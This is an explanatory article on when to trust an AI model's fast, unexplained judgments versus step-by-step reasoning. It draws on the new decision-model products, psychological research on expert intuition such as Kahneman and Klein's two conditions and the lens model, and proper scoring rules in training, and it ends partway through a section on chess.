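# When to trust an AI model's direct answer and when to ask for step-by-step reasoning

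## What is a fast, unexplained model judgment?

An AI model can answer a question immediately, without giving reasons, or write out intermediate steps before answering. Answering immediately is faster and cheaper. On some questions it is just as accurate, but on others the model gets the right answer only if it writes out the steps. Anyone who builds software on these models has to choose between the two, often for millions of cases that no person will ever look at, and it is hard to know beforehand which cases need the steps.

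Most of the models concerned are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its core is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose settings the developers have adjusted using enormous amounts of text. In a forward pass, the network takes the prompt's tokens as numbers, runs them through its layers once, from first to last, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. If the text so far consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, these probabilities are written P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ). To write a sentence, the software uses the probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 forward passes.

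A direct answer is one a model gives without first writing any reasoning. The shortest direct answers come from a single forward pass through the network. That pass involves a lot of arithmetic, but a hard question goes through the same number of layers as an easy one, and none of the intermediate work appears as text.

### One support ticket, three ways

A company that sells payroll software might rate each customer's message for urgency, from 1 (whenever convenient) to 5 (today). At noon on a Wednesday, a customer writes that the payroll export has failed since Monday. The customer says there is no rush, but staff get paid on Friday and the bank wants the file one full working day ahead.

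The company can send this ticket to a language model with the rating scale and an instruction to reply with a single number. The model then computes probabilities for the next token. Suppose the tokens 1 to 5 get 0.02, 0.08, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15. The software picks the most likely rating, 3, and files the ticket. The words "no rush" may have lowered the rating, but there is no way to tell from the output.

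The company can instead ask the same model to work through the deadlines before it gives the number. The intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer are its chain of thought. Here, the model might write that pay goes out on Friday and the bank needs all of Thursday, so the file has to reach the bank tonight, and then give a rating of 5. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for later passes. When the network produces the rating, its input therefore includes the words "has to reach the bank tonight", which were not there when it had to give the number straight away.

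A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Although the original prompt asks only for a number, such a model may write several hundred tokens of working, trying more than one reading of the bank's rule, before it answers 5. Developers get this behavior largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. The reward typically goes to final answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Some providers then show the customer only a summary of the working, or none of it. A bare 5 on the screen is therefore a direct answer only if the model wrote no steps before it.

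This ticket suits the slower methods because the right rating depends on counting days. A message such as "I forgot my password" needs no counting, so 300 tokens of step-by-step reasoning would probably waste money.

### Models that only give direct answers

Spam filters have produced unexplained scores for decades. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practical handbook by an information retrieval researcher, puts the text classifiers of the late 2010s in the same broad family as the products described below. But someone usually had to train each of those classifiers for a single task. A developer can ask a language model a new question in ordinary English and get an answer within a minute. Until recently that answer came as text, so the developer could always ask for reasons too.

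On September 14, 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that returns probabilities over preset answers and writes no text. TypeSafe calls it a "System One model". The programmer Simon Willison prefers "decision model", a name he credits to Maggie Appleton, and that term is now in common use.

Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes how it works from the user's side. The developer puts together a "state", which is a piece of text, a list of texts or a set of named values, and which might describe a customer, an article or a support ticket. With the state go one or more questions, of three types:

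- A yes/no question is a statement, such as "this customer will miss a legal deadline". Jev returns a number between 0 and 1 for how probable it is that the statement is true.
- A choice question comes with a list of options, such as billing, technical and sales. Jev returns a probability for each, and a confidence score for its pick.
- A score question comes with a sequence of described levels, such as the five levels of urgency. Jev returns a number somewhere along the scale, which need not be a whole one.

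One way to get that last kind of figure is to average the levels, weighting each by its probability. The invented figures for the payroll ticket would give 1 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.15 = 3.48. Jev evaluates all the questions in parallel, so forty questions about a ticket should take about as long as one.

Almeida (2026), who founded TypeSafe and earlier worked at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT, makes large claims for Jev in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*. He gives its response time as 70 to 500 milliseconds, against 3 to 329 seconds for leading language models, and says it matches their intelligence on suitable questions. He also says that Jev "can't" hallucinate. This is true in a narrow sense. Jev writes no text, so it cannot make up a court case or a quotation, and the developer fixes the possible answers in advance, so it cannot return one in the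 wrong form. However, it can still assign a probability of 0.97 to the wrong option.

How much faster a specialized model is depends heavily on the model it is compared with. Roitman says ordinary language models take half a second to five seconds per decision and specialized ones take 10 to 70 milliseconds, but warns that the gap varies with model size, input length and hardware. OpenAI claims a much smaller speed advantage for its own product, as discussed below. Even modest savings add up, though, when software makes many decisions in a row. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, repeats Microsoft's example that an extra 100 milliseconds on each of 20 successive decisions adds two seconds to a job.

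Competitors arrived within weeks. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026), dated October 1, announced two open-source decision models, Clef and Clef-flash, and a service that lets developers train them further on their own data. The models handle yes/no, multiple-choice and ranking tasks and, according to Slashdot's *Cloudflare Tries to Outplay Jev With Open-Weight Clef Models* (2026), accept images and video as well as text.

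Developers had access to OpenAI's Decisions API by October 6, and OpenAI opened it for general use on October 22. (An API lets one program call another.) OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes it as a way to put questions with bounded answers to GPT-6 Luna, one of the company's ordinary language models, up to ten times faster than through the usual interface. Its three question types, predicate, choice and score, are nearly the same as Jev's but have different names. Willison's *Release* (2026) reports that when he sent it a photograph of two pelicans and asked whether the image contained any mammals, it returned only a probability of 0.0.

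Microsoft had released Microsoft-Decision-1 by mid-October. Smith reports that Microsoft made it by further training Qwen3.5-9B, a freely downloadable language model, to score a set of answers in a single pass. Perplexity, the AI search company, followed with two models for classifying, routing and scoring. EconoTimes reported their prices on October 17 in *Perplexity Sets Input Fees for Two Decision Models at $0.01 and $0.02* (2026). Google joined on November 11 with a model that *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) advertises as evaluating 1,000 questions in one pass.

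Low prices explain much of the rush. TypeSafe and Microsoft both charge $0.042 per million input tokens, OpenAI charges $0.10, and Perplexity's cheaper model costs $0.01. If a support ticket and its questions come to 500 tokens, rating a million tickets costs $21 with Jev, $50 with OpenAI and $5 with Perplexity. At these prices, a developer can replace hand-written rules with a model's judgments at thousands of points in a program, and nobody will read the results one at a time. So far, most of the published figures on the accuracy of these judgments come from the sellers.

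### "System 1" and "System 2"

TypeSafe took its product category from psychology. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized the distinction between System 1 and System 2 thinking. System 1 is fast, automatic and intuitive, and is used for tasks such as recognizing a face or sensing anger in a voice. System 2 is slow and effortful, and is used for tasks such as long division. Kahneman treated the two systems as convenient characters for describing how people think, not as physical parts of the brain.

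The labels are even looser when applied to AI, and writers use them inconsistently. Roitman calls large language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce text token by token. But a language model that replies "3" to the payroll ticket has deliberated no more than Jev would. It is clearer to label the answer than the machine, because the same network can give a direct answer to one prompt and a reasoned one to the next. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Luna in both forms. Jev can also be made to produce text piece by piece. Programmer Kyle Pena built a chat program by repeatedly asking it which symbol should come next in the reply. The program could chat, though terribly by Willison's account.

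When a model reasons step by step, the same network that gives direct answers runs many forward passes, each using the text from earlier ones. In people, quick judgment and deliberate reasoning seem to be related differently, since a person with a hunch can feel that something is off, stop and think again. A decision model stops once it returns its probabilities. A probability near 0.5 may serve as a warning, but only if a person or the surrounding program acts on it.

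The two kinds of quick judgment also have different origins. A nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse comes from years of caring for patients, while a model's judgment comes from text and whatever its developers rewarded in training, so the model may fail on different cases than a nurse would. The shared name is not evidence that psychologists' findings about human intuition apply to a model's direct answers, although they may well apply.

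### Three things "trust" can mean

People who say they trust a model's direct answer may mean that the answer is usually right, that they know how often such answers are wrong, or that someone can check why the model gave it. People switch between these meanings without noticing, but a system can satisfy any one of them without the others.

Suppose the payroll company has a model that rates 97 tickets in 100 correctly, but the company has never measured the error rate and could not defend a rating to a customer. Now suppose it has a worse model that gets one ticket in five wrong, and it knows this from testing the model on several thousand tickets that staff had already rated. It can plan around that error rate, for instance by having a person check every ticket rated 1 or 2. Or suppose it uses no model, only a rule that gives a 5 to every message containing the word "outage". Anyone can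 see why a ticket got its rating, but the ratings will often be bad.

Companies tend to report tests with too few cases to establish a model's error rate. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes Biswaroop Palit of the document-storage company Box, who says that the Decisions API sorted insurance certificates about five times faster than OpenAI's ordinary interface and just as accurately. The test had 30 cases. A model with a true error rate of 10% would get all 30 right about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so even a perfect score would not have ruled out that error rate.

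An overall accuracy rate may not be enough either. Almeida argues that a model that is right 95% of the time cannot automate a task unless it also flags the other 5%. This is a reason to attach a probability to every answer, as all these products do. Box, for example, sends its low-confidence documents to human reviewers. The method depends on calibration, which means that answers given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Smith advises companies to test calibration on their own labeled data before relying on the probabilities.

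Decision models are least helpful when a user wants to check the reasons for a judgment. Willison points out that if Jev marks a message as spam, the user cannot find out which features of the message were decisive. He had Jev score every city in the San Francisco Bay Area on the question "Good city?" Cupertino, a wealthy suburb, came top, and East Palo Alto, a much poorer one, came bottom. He could not tell from the scores alone whether the ranking reflected income, crime figures, reputation or a more troubling factor.

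A model that writes text at least gives the user something to examine, though people disagree about how useful that is. In *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers*, Rao (2026), who works for the IT services company Persistent Systems, holds that generated text often contains the reasoning that led to the model's conclusion. Willison is more doubtful, because a language model will generate a justification for its decisions on request, but nobody can guarantee that the justification is accurate. If he is right, a chain of thought can make an answer more likely to be correct while the reason for the answer remains unknown.

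The kind of trust needed depends on who is affected by the answer. A known error rate can be enough for a company that sorts a million tickets, but a job applicant whom a model has ranked last will want to know why. Willison hopes that nobody uses Jev to rank job applicants.

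## When is an expert's intuition worth trusting?

Psychologists have disagreed about how far to trust people who judge quickly and cannot say why. Gary Klein built his career on studying experts whose snap judgments saved lives, while Daniel Kahneman studied experts whose confident judgments were less accurate than simple arithmetic. The two spent several years working out where they disagreed and found, to their surprise, that they mostly agreed. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, sets out two conditions under which an expert's intuition is likely to reflect real skill.

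### Firefighters and nurses

In 1985 Klein's research company interviewed 26 fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire, who had an average of 23 years of experience. Each commander described one unusual incident, and the interviewers identified 156 points in these accounts where the commander could have acted differently. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, report that the commanders compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of these points. At more than 80%, they recognized the situation as a familiar type and took the action that usually went with it. They usually considered only one option, although the researchers had expected them to weigh two.

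Klein calls this process recognition-primed decision making. A commander recognizes a familiar kind of fire, and a plausible action comes to mind. The commander then checks it with a little deliberate thinking, by imagining carrying it out in this particular building. If it seems to work, the crew goes ahead. If there is a snag, the commander adjusts the plan, and if no easy adjustment will fix it, imagines the next most plausible action.

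The commanders described their decisions from memory, and Klein and colleagues accept that such accounts are only indirect evidence of what the commanders were thinking. To avoid leading them, the interviewers first asked about deliberate comparisons between options, and looked for other explanations only when a commander could not describe any such comparison. A bigger limitation is that the interviews did not measure how often the commanders' decisions were right. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that researchers in this tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and past success, because few of these jobs produce a score.

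A study of nurses in neonatal intensive care provides a better check on intuition. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew, which is a common difficulty. The researchers identified the nurses' cues by asking about particular babies. Some cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training program. Kahneman and Klein do not report how often the nurses also suspected infection in healthy babies, so the case is better evidence that the cues exist than that the nurses used them well.

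The psychologist Herbert Simon offered an explanation that covers both groups. He studied chess masters, who spot a good move within seconds because they have learned to recognize an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. In his view, intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", in which a cue in the situation prompts the expert to recall the answer from memory.

### Clinicians and formulas

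Skepticism about expert intuition goes back to Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. Most of the experts were clinical psychologists, and the outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study. Meehl blamed this partly on clinicians' neglect of base rates, meaning how common an outcome is in a group. If 2% of a hospital's patients become violent, a clinician who predicts violence for 20% of them will be wrong about at least nine in ten of those patients, however convincing each case seems.

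A later review by William Grove and colleagues covered 136 studies and gave a milder result. Formulas did better in 63 of them and clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, when he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching a candidate's field tests and holding an interview, he felt sure how well that person would do. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

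*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) compared clinicians with formulas that imitated them. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to look at 861 psychiatric patients' scores on a personality questionnaire and rate how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores that best reproduced their ratings. He did not use the patients' diagnoses to build these formulas, so each contained only the psychologist's own way of weighing the scores. He then compared the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' ratings with the diagnoses. In the results below, a correlation of 0 means the ratings had no linear relationship to the diagnoses, and 1 means a perfect match.

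| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula imitating a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Simple formula: add three scores, subtract two | 0.44 |
| Best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores | 0.46 |

The formulas that imitated the psychologists did better than the psychologists themselves, even when Goldberg built them on a small set of patients and tested them on new ones. The likely reason is that a formula always gives the same rating to the same scores, whereas a psychologist may rate them differently on different days.

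The improvement was small, however, and averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings also produced one, because it canceled out much of the random variation. The average did slightly better than the formula that imitated it (0.35 against 0.33). A formula built to predict the diagnosis itself produced a far larger improvement than either method.

### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein concluded that both traditions were right about the experts they had studied. The difference lay in where those experts worked and what they had been able to learn there. For an intuition to be skilled, two conditions must hold:

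- **The environment is regular.** There are stable relationships between cues that someone could objectively identify and later events, or between those cues and the outcomes of possible actions. Kahneman and Klein call this a "high-validity" environment.
- **The expert has had an adequate opportunity to learn these relationships.** This takes prolonged practice, with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

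The cues must exist, but the expert doesn't need to be able to name them. A small child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to explain how. If both conditions hold, Kahneman and Klein expect anyone with enough talent to develop skill eventually. An intuition can still be correct when either condition fails, but only by luck.

Kahneman and Klein place medicine and firefighting in environments of fairly high validity. A building about to collapse very probably shows some sign of it beforehand, and so does a baby about to become ill. In "zero-validity" environments, outcomes are effectively unpredictable. Their examples include long-term political forecasting and predicting the price of an individual stock. If public information reliably showed that a stock would rise, investors would already have bought it and pushed up the price.

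A regular environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, because good moves in both reliably improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it. Suppose a poker player can recognize even-money bets that win 55% of the time. An observer would learn almost nothing about the player's skill from one bet. But after 1,000 such bets of a dollar each, the player will be ahead by $100 on average and have less than a 0.1% chance of having lost money.

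Even in a regular environment, experience doesn't help experts with situations they have never had a chance to learn. Firefighters who know house fires well may misjudge a fire in a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding, because hardly anyone has practiced on such a fire, even though physics governs both.

### Experts who are skilled at only part of their job

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, suggested that researchers disagreed about experts because they studied different fields. Those who found flawed judgment had mostly looked at people who predict human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found impressive skill had looked at fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable. In his theory, competence depends on the expert's knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills and decision strategies, and on whether the task is suitable,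 a factor earlier researchers had neglected.

Shanteau's review of the evidence found real expertise in groups including livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, grain inspectors, accountants and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The tasks on which experts did well tended to have predictable outcomes and good feedback, and to involve things that do not change while being judged, such as a sample of grain.

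Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some tasks in a profession but not others, and they believe it is the rule in most professions. An auditor may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A job title is therefore poor evidence of skill at any particular task.

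A small change in the question can move an expert from a predictable task to an unpredictable one. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), a review of the research, gives the example of a financial analyst. The analyst can work out what a company's stock should be worth from its earnings and the market's current price-to-earnings ratio. Predicting whether the price will rise next month is harder, because competing investors have already used the same information. The analyst may still feel equally competent at both tasks.

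Klein had mostly studied people who perform one task repeatedly, and was impressed by how the best of them notice when a case fits no familiar pattern. Kahneman was more interested in professionals who carry their confidence from a task they have mastered to one they have not. Psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, for example, may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, but the feedback on their long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous.

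### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein warn that people cannot tell by how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill or from a mental shortcut. A well-known puzzle shows how convincing a wrong intuition can be. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Almost everyone thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half of the students at top American universities gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90% at less selective ones. Many people felt no need to check their answer, although checking takes only a few seconds.

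Confidence tends to depend on how well the available information fits together, regardless of its quality. A manager who hears the same rumor from three colleagues may feel very sure of it, even if all three heard it from the same person.

Confidence is sometimes a good guide, though. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who say they are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. But when weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They make a forecast every day and know within 24 hours whether it was right. Experienced bridge players are similarly well calibrated. People can apparently learn to judge their own reliability, but only under much the same conditions that let them learn the task. Someone else's confidence is therefore of little use until we know how they acquired it.

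### Misleading feedback

People can learn the wrong lesson even from fast, clear feedback. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early 20th-century physician in New York who was famous for diagnosing typhoid fever before the symptoms were obvious. He felt patients' tongues, and the patients he picked out always came down with the disease, because he was infecting them himself by not washing his hands between patients.

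Robin Hogarth had used this story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a "wicked" learning environment, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a "kind" one it is plentiful and accurate. The 2015 paper defines the difference more exactly, by comparing the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which the person applies the lesson. Its main example is a personnel manager who selects job applicants using a test. If new applicants resemble past ones, the environment is kind, even if luck makes the test an imperfect guide. It becomes wicked when the two settings differ systematically, which can happen in several ways:

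- The company hires only people with high scores, so the manager never finds out how those with low scores would have done.
- The local university lowers its standards and the strongest candidates stop applying, but the manager does not know this.
- New employees get excellent mentors, so they do well whether or not the test picked the right people.
- The manager goes by applicants' appearance, which has nothing to do with how well they work.

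In such cases more experience may only make the manager more confident, because each new case has the same defect as the earlier ones. Larrick and Feiler describe a similar problem in retail. A store manager who has stock left at the end of the month knows exactly what the demand was, but one who sells out knows only that it was higher than the stock. People in this position come to underestimate demand, even when they are trained in inventory management and have a financial incentive to get it right.

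Hogarth's work adds to Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. Feedback has to come from cases that resemble the ones the expert will face, and the expert's own actions must not have produced the result. The typhoid physician had years of practice and quick, unequivocal feedback, but he never saw what happened to patients he had not touched.

### The lens model

Psychologists can measure an expert's skill separately from the predictability of the environment by using the lens model, which grew out of the work of Egon Brunswik. A researcher collects a set of cases, each with its cues, the judge's prediction and the actual outcome. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the cues that best fits the outcomes, and another that best fits the judge's predictions. The following equation connects the two:

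rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the predictions and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the environment, meaning the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best fits them.
- Rₛ is the judge's consistency, meaning the correlation between the predictions and the weighted sum that best fits them.
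- G is the judge's knowledge of the cues, meaning the correlation between the two weighted sums. It equals 1 if the judge weighs the cues in the right proportions.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of the predictions that the weighted sums fail to explain. It is positive if the judge notices something real that the sums miss, such as a cue that is not on the researcher's list.

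The equation comes from splitting both the outcomes and the predictions into an explained part and a remainder. The fitting leaves each remainder uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues, so accuracy can come only from a correlation between the two explained parts or between the two remainders. If the outcomes and the predictions each have a standard deviation of 1, the explained parts have standard deviations of Rₑ and Rₛ, and the remainders have √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²). Multiplying the two standard deviations in each pair by the pair's correlation gives the equation's two terms.

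If a judge weighs the cues perfectly (G = 1) and notices nothing beyond them (C = 0), the equation reduces to predictability times consistency. When both are 0.9, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If predictability drops to 0.3 and consistency stays the same, accuracy falls to 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Further practice could at best raise it to 0.3.

The equation also explains Goldberg's result. For his typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first term is 0.24 and the second is about 0.05, for a total of 0.29, which matches the measured 0.28 apart from rounding and averaging. A formula that imitates the psychologist is perfectly consistent, so Rₛ rises to 1, but it loses the second term because it uses only the 11 scores. That leaves 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Much of the psychologists' inaccuracy came from the environment, since even the best weighted sum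 of the scores would have reached only 0.46.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered lens model figures for 259 tasks from 78 papers. On average, accuracy was 0.55, predictability 0.79, knowledge of the cues 0.81 and consistency 0.80. Some of their findings don't fit the two conditions well. People knew the cues no better in predictable tasks than in unpredictable ones, and accuracy correlated more strongly with knowledge of the cues (0.77) than with predictability (0.40). Experts were also no more accurate than novices.

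Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that people improved more when they learned the outcome of each judgment. Information about how the cues were related to the outcome did help. But the learning studies averaged only about 100 rounds of practice, while a nurse on a ward has years, and most of the tasks in the collection came from laboratories. The results suggest that people learn slowly from outcomes alone, particularly when they don't know what to look for, but they do not rule out that the nurse could eventually learn this way.

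### Is the argument circular?

A skeptic might object that people recognize a regular environment only by seeing experts succeed in it, which would make it empty to say that experts succeed in regular environments. Kahneman and Klein admit that the validity of an environment "is not always easy" to determine, and one of their own examples is open to this objection. Nobody knew how Philip Tetlock's study of long-term political forecasts would turn out when he began it, but about 15 years later it was clear that the experts had done no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein take this failure as a sign that such events are unpredictable. If the failure were the only evidence for that, unpredictability could not also explain why the experts failed.

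The lens model avoids this problem because a researcher can measure predictability from a record of cues and outcomes, without involving any expert. The researcher fits the best statistical model to some of the cases and tests it on the rest, because a model with many cues can fit past cases by chance. Goldberg's figure of 0.46 did not depend on any psychologist's judgment of the questionnaires.

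Separate measurements make it possible to find experts who fail in a regular environment, and baseball seems to provide some. Scouts and managers watched players for years and saw how they turned out, but Kahneman and Klein report that these experts paid too much attention to things like a player's looks. Larrick and Feiler add that professional teams overvalued speed compared with patience and power at bat until analysts went through the statistics. The experts had missed cues that were available, a counterexample that would be impossible if the theory were circular. The case also suggests that Kahneman and Klein were too optimistic in expecting talented people to pick up valid cues with enough practice and feedback.

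If a model predicts new cases well, that shows the environment is regular, at least for now. Poor predictions are weaker evidence that the environment is irregular, because the model may only have the wrong cues. Before the interviews with the neonatal nurses, a model built from the published signs of infection would have left out some of the cues the nurses relied on. In the equation, knowledge that the model misses appears in C. If C were 0.5 for the judge working where measured predictability is 0.3, accuracy would be 0.48 instead of 0.27.

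A statistical model is the best test of regularity, but building one requires a suitable list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that stay much the same. Where these exist, people can often use the model instead of the expert, so the test is available mainly where intuition is least needed. A commander deciding whether to pull a crew out of a burning building has no such model. To judge whether to trust that commander's intuition, one has to rely on looser evidence, such as whether there is a physical reason to expect warning signs and whether commanders usually find out if they were right.

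### What the conditions leave out

Kahneman and Klein do not say how regular an environment has to be. They describe the extremes, but most jobs fall somewhere between, and whether an accuracy of 0.27 is good enough depends on how serious mistakes are and what the alternative is. Often the alternative is a formula. By their account, formulas do much better than people in two situations. The first is when cues are weak, because a formula can detect them and use them consistently. In lending, for example, few borrowers default and the signs are faint, so formulas have largely replaced loan officers' judgment, making decisions faster and fairer. The second is when the environment is almost perfectly predictable, because a formula avoids people's occasional lapses of attention.

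The conditions also focus on what individuals learn from their own cases, but Larrick and Feiler point out that much expertise comes from other people. We can be told which mushrooms are poisonous, and medical students study the results of thousands of earlier cases before they treat a patient. This fits Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that people learn best when someone tells them how the cues work. An expert whose own feedback is poor may still have sound intuitions if the profession has kept good records and taught from them. But a profession can also pass on its mistakes, as doctors did for centuries with bloodletting.

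The conditions also don't settle whether an expert would do better by thinking longer. Careful reasoning helps correct the mistaken intuition about the bat and the ball, but some studies have found that people judge worse when they have to give reasons. In a zero-validity environment, reasoning can't help because the available information doesn't predict the outcome. An investor who spends a week analyzing where a stock will be next year has no better basis for a prediction than one who guesses.

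## Do the two conditions carry over to AI models?

Kahneman and Klein wrote about people, but their two conditions make sense for anything that learns from examples. A model's direct answers should be reliable if the environment is regular and training gave the model enough good feedback. The main difference is that a nurse keeps learning on the ward for decades, whereas most models learn from cases their developers collected and then stay fixed in use. The conditions therefore have to hold for the training data, and that data has to match the work the model is given.

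### Regularity depends on the input

An environment can be regular even when the model's input lacks the cues needed to predict it. Suppose a payroll customer's contract sets a deadline for fixing failed exports, but the company sends the model only the customer's message. Someone with the contract could rate the ticket correctly every time, but no model could do so from the message alone. In the lens model, predictability (Rₑ) depends on which cues the researcher includes, and for an AI model only the cues in its input count. A decision model can't gather more cues than the developer sent, as an uneasy nurse can by going back to look at the baby again.

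The cases a model handles in use also have to resemble those in training, as Hogarth and colleagues required for people. A company that trains a model on last year's tickets may launch a new product in January, and its customers may describe problems that aren't in the training data. Researchers call such cases "out-of-distribution". Developers usually test a model on examples they held back from training, which shows whether the inputs contain useful cues. But those examples come from the same source and period as the training data, so the test can't show how well the model will handle January's tickets.

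### What each stage of training rewards

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and each stage compares the model's output with something different.

The first and largest stage of training is next-token prediction. Software gives the network the start of a passage, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the network's settings to make that token more probable. The network gets trillions of these corrections, each immediate and unambiguous, which is faster and more plentiful feedback than any human expert gets. However, it is corrected against what somebody wrote, which may not be true. If half of the articles about a disease recommend an outdated treatment, this stage trains the network to give that treatment a probability of one half.

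In a later stage of training, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers often train a second network to predict these choices and use its predictions as the reward. This rewards approval, which is a good substitute for correctness if the raters can check the answer, as with a translation into their own language. If they can't, they may prefer a confident, well-written mistake to a correct answer that sounds unsure.

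When a program checks a model's answers during training, the model gets no reward for a wrong answer, however persuasive it is. This requires questions with a known solution or an automatic test, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks. Even then, a lucky guess can get as much reward as a sound solution.

Training on recorded outcomes comes closest to an expert's practice. The model predicts something that the input doesn't reveal, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, and the software compares the prediction with what happened. Developers can use decades of records instead of waiting for new results. But these records can have the same gap as those of Hogarth's personnel manager. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have.

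The same model may therefore have had excellent feedback on multiplication and almost none on whether tickets that sounded urgent really were.

### Why a proper scoring rule is good feedback

An outcome doesn't directly show whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it rains, 70% may still have been too low or too high. A scoring rule turns outcomes into feedback on probabilities. One of the simplest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with lower scores being better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

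Suppose an event has a true probability q, given the cues in the input, and the model gives it a probability p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on the forecast, and (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The model therefore gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called "proper". If q is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

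The two terms correspond roughly to the two conditions. Feedback can reduce (p − q)², the error from poor learning, but not q(1 − q), which comes from the environment and is largest when the event is 50% likely given the cues.

Many natural scoring rules are not proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. For q = 0.7 this equals 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1, so the rule rewards false certainty. Rewarding only correct answers has the same effect. A model that answers "yes" with probability p earns one point with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4p in this example, so training pushes p towards 1.

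*Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026) shows how to fix the reward. The training software subtracts from it the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer. "Yes" then earns q − p on average, and "no" earns (1 − q) − (1 − p), which is p − q. If p is below q, "yes" earns a positive reward on average and "no" a negative one, so training raises p until it reaches q.

Next-token prediction already uses a proper scoring rule. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual token, and its expected value is also lowest at the true probability. The usual problem with this stage is that the rule rewards accurate estimates of how often people write something, rather than how likely it is to be true.

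### Chess without search

Chess satisfies both conditions unusually well. The rules never change, and the position on the board almost completely determines how good each move is. Traditional chess programs find good moves by searching through huge numbers of possible continuations. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a neural network could learn to judge moves without searching.

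The researchers, nearly all of them at Google DeepMind, took 10 million games from the website Lichess. They had Stockfish, the strongest chess program of the time, spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take one machine about 8,864 days to compute. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable settings to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program has the network rate every legal move once, without looking at any replies, and plays the highest-rated one.

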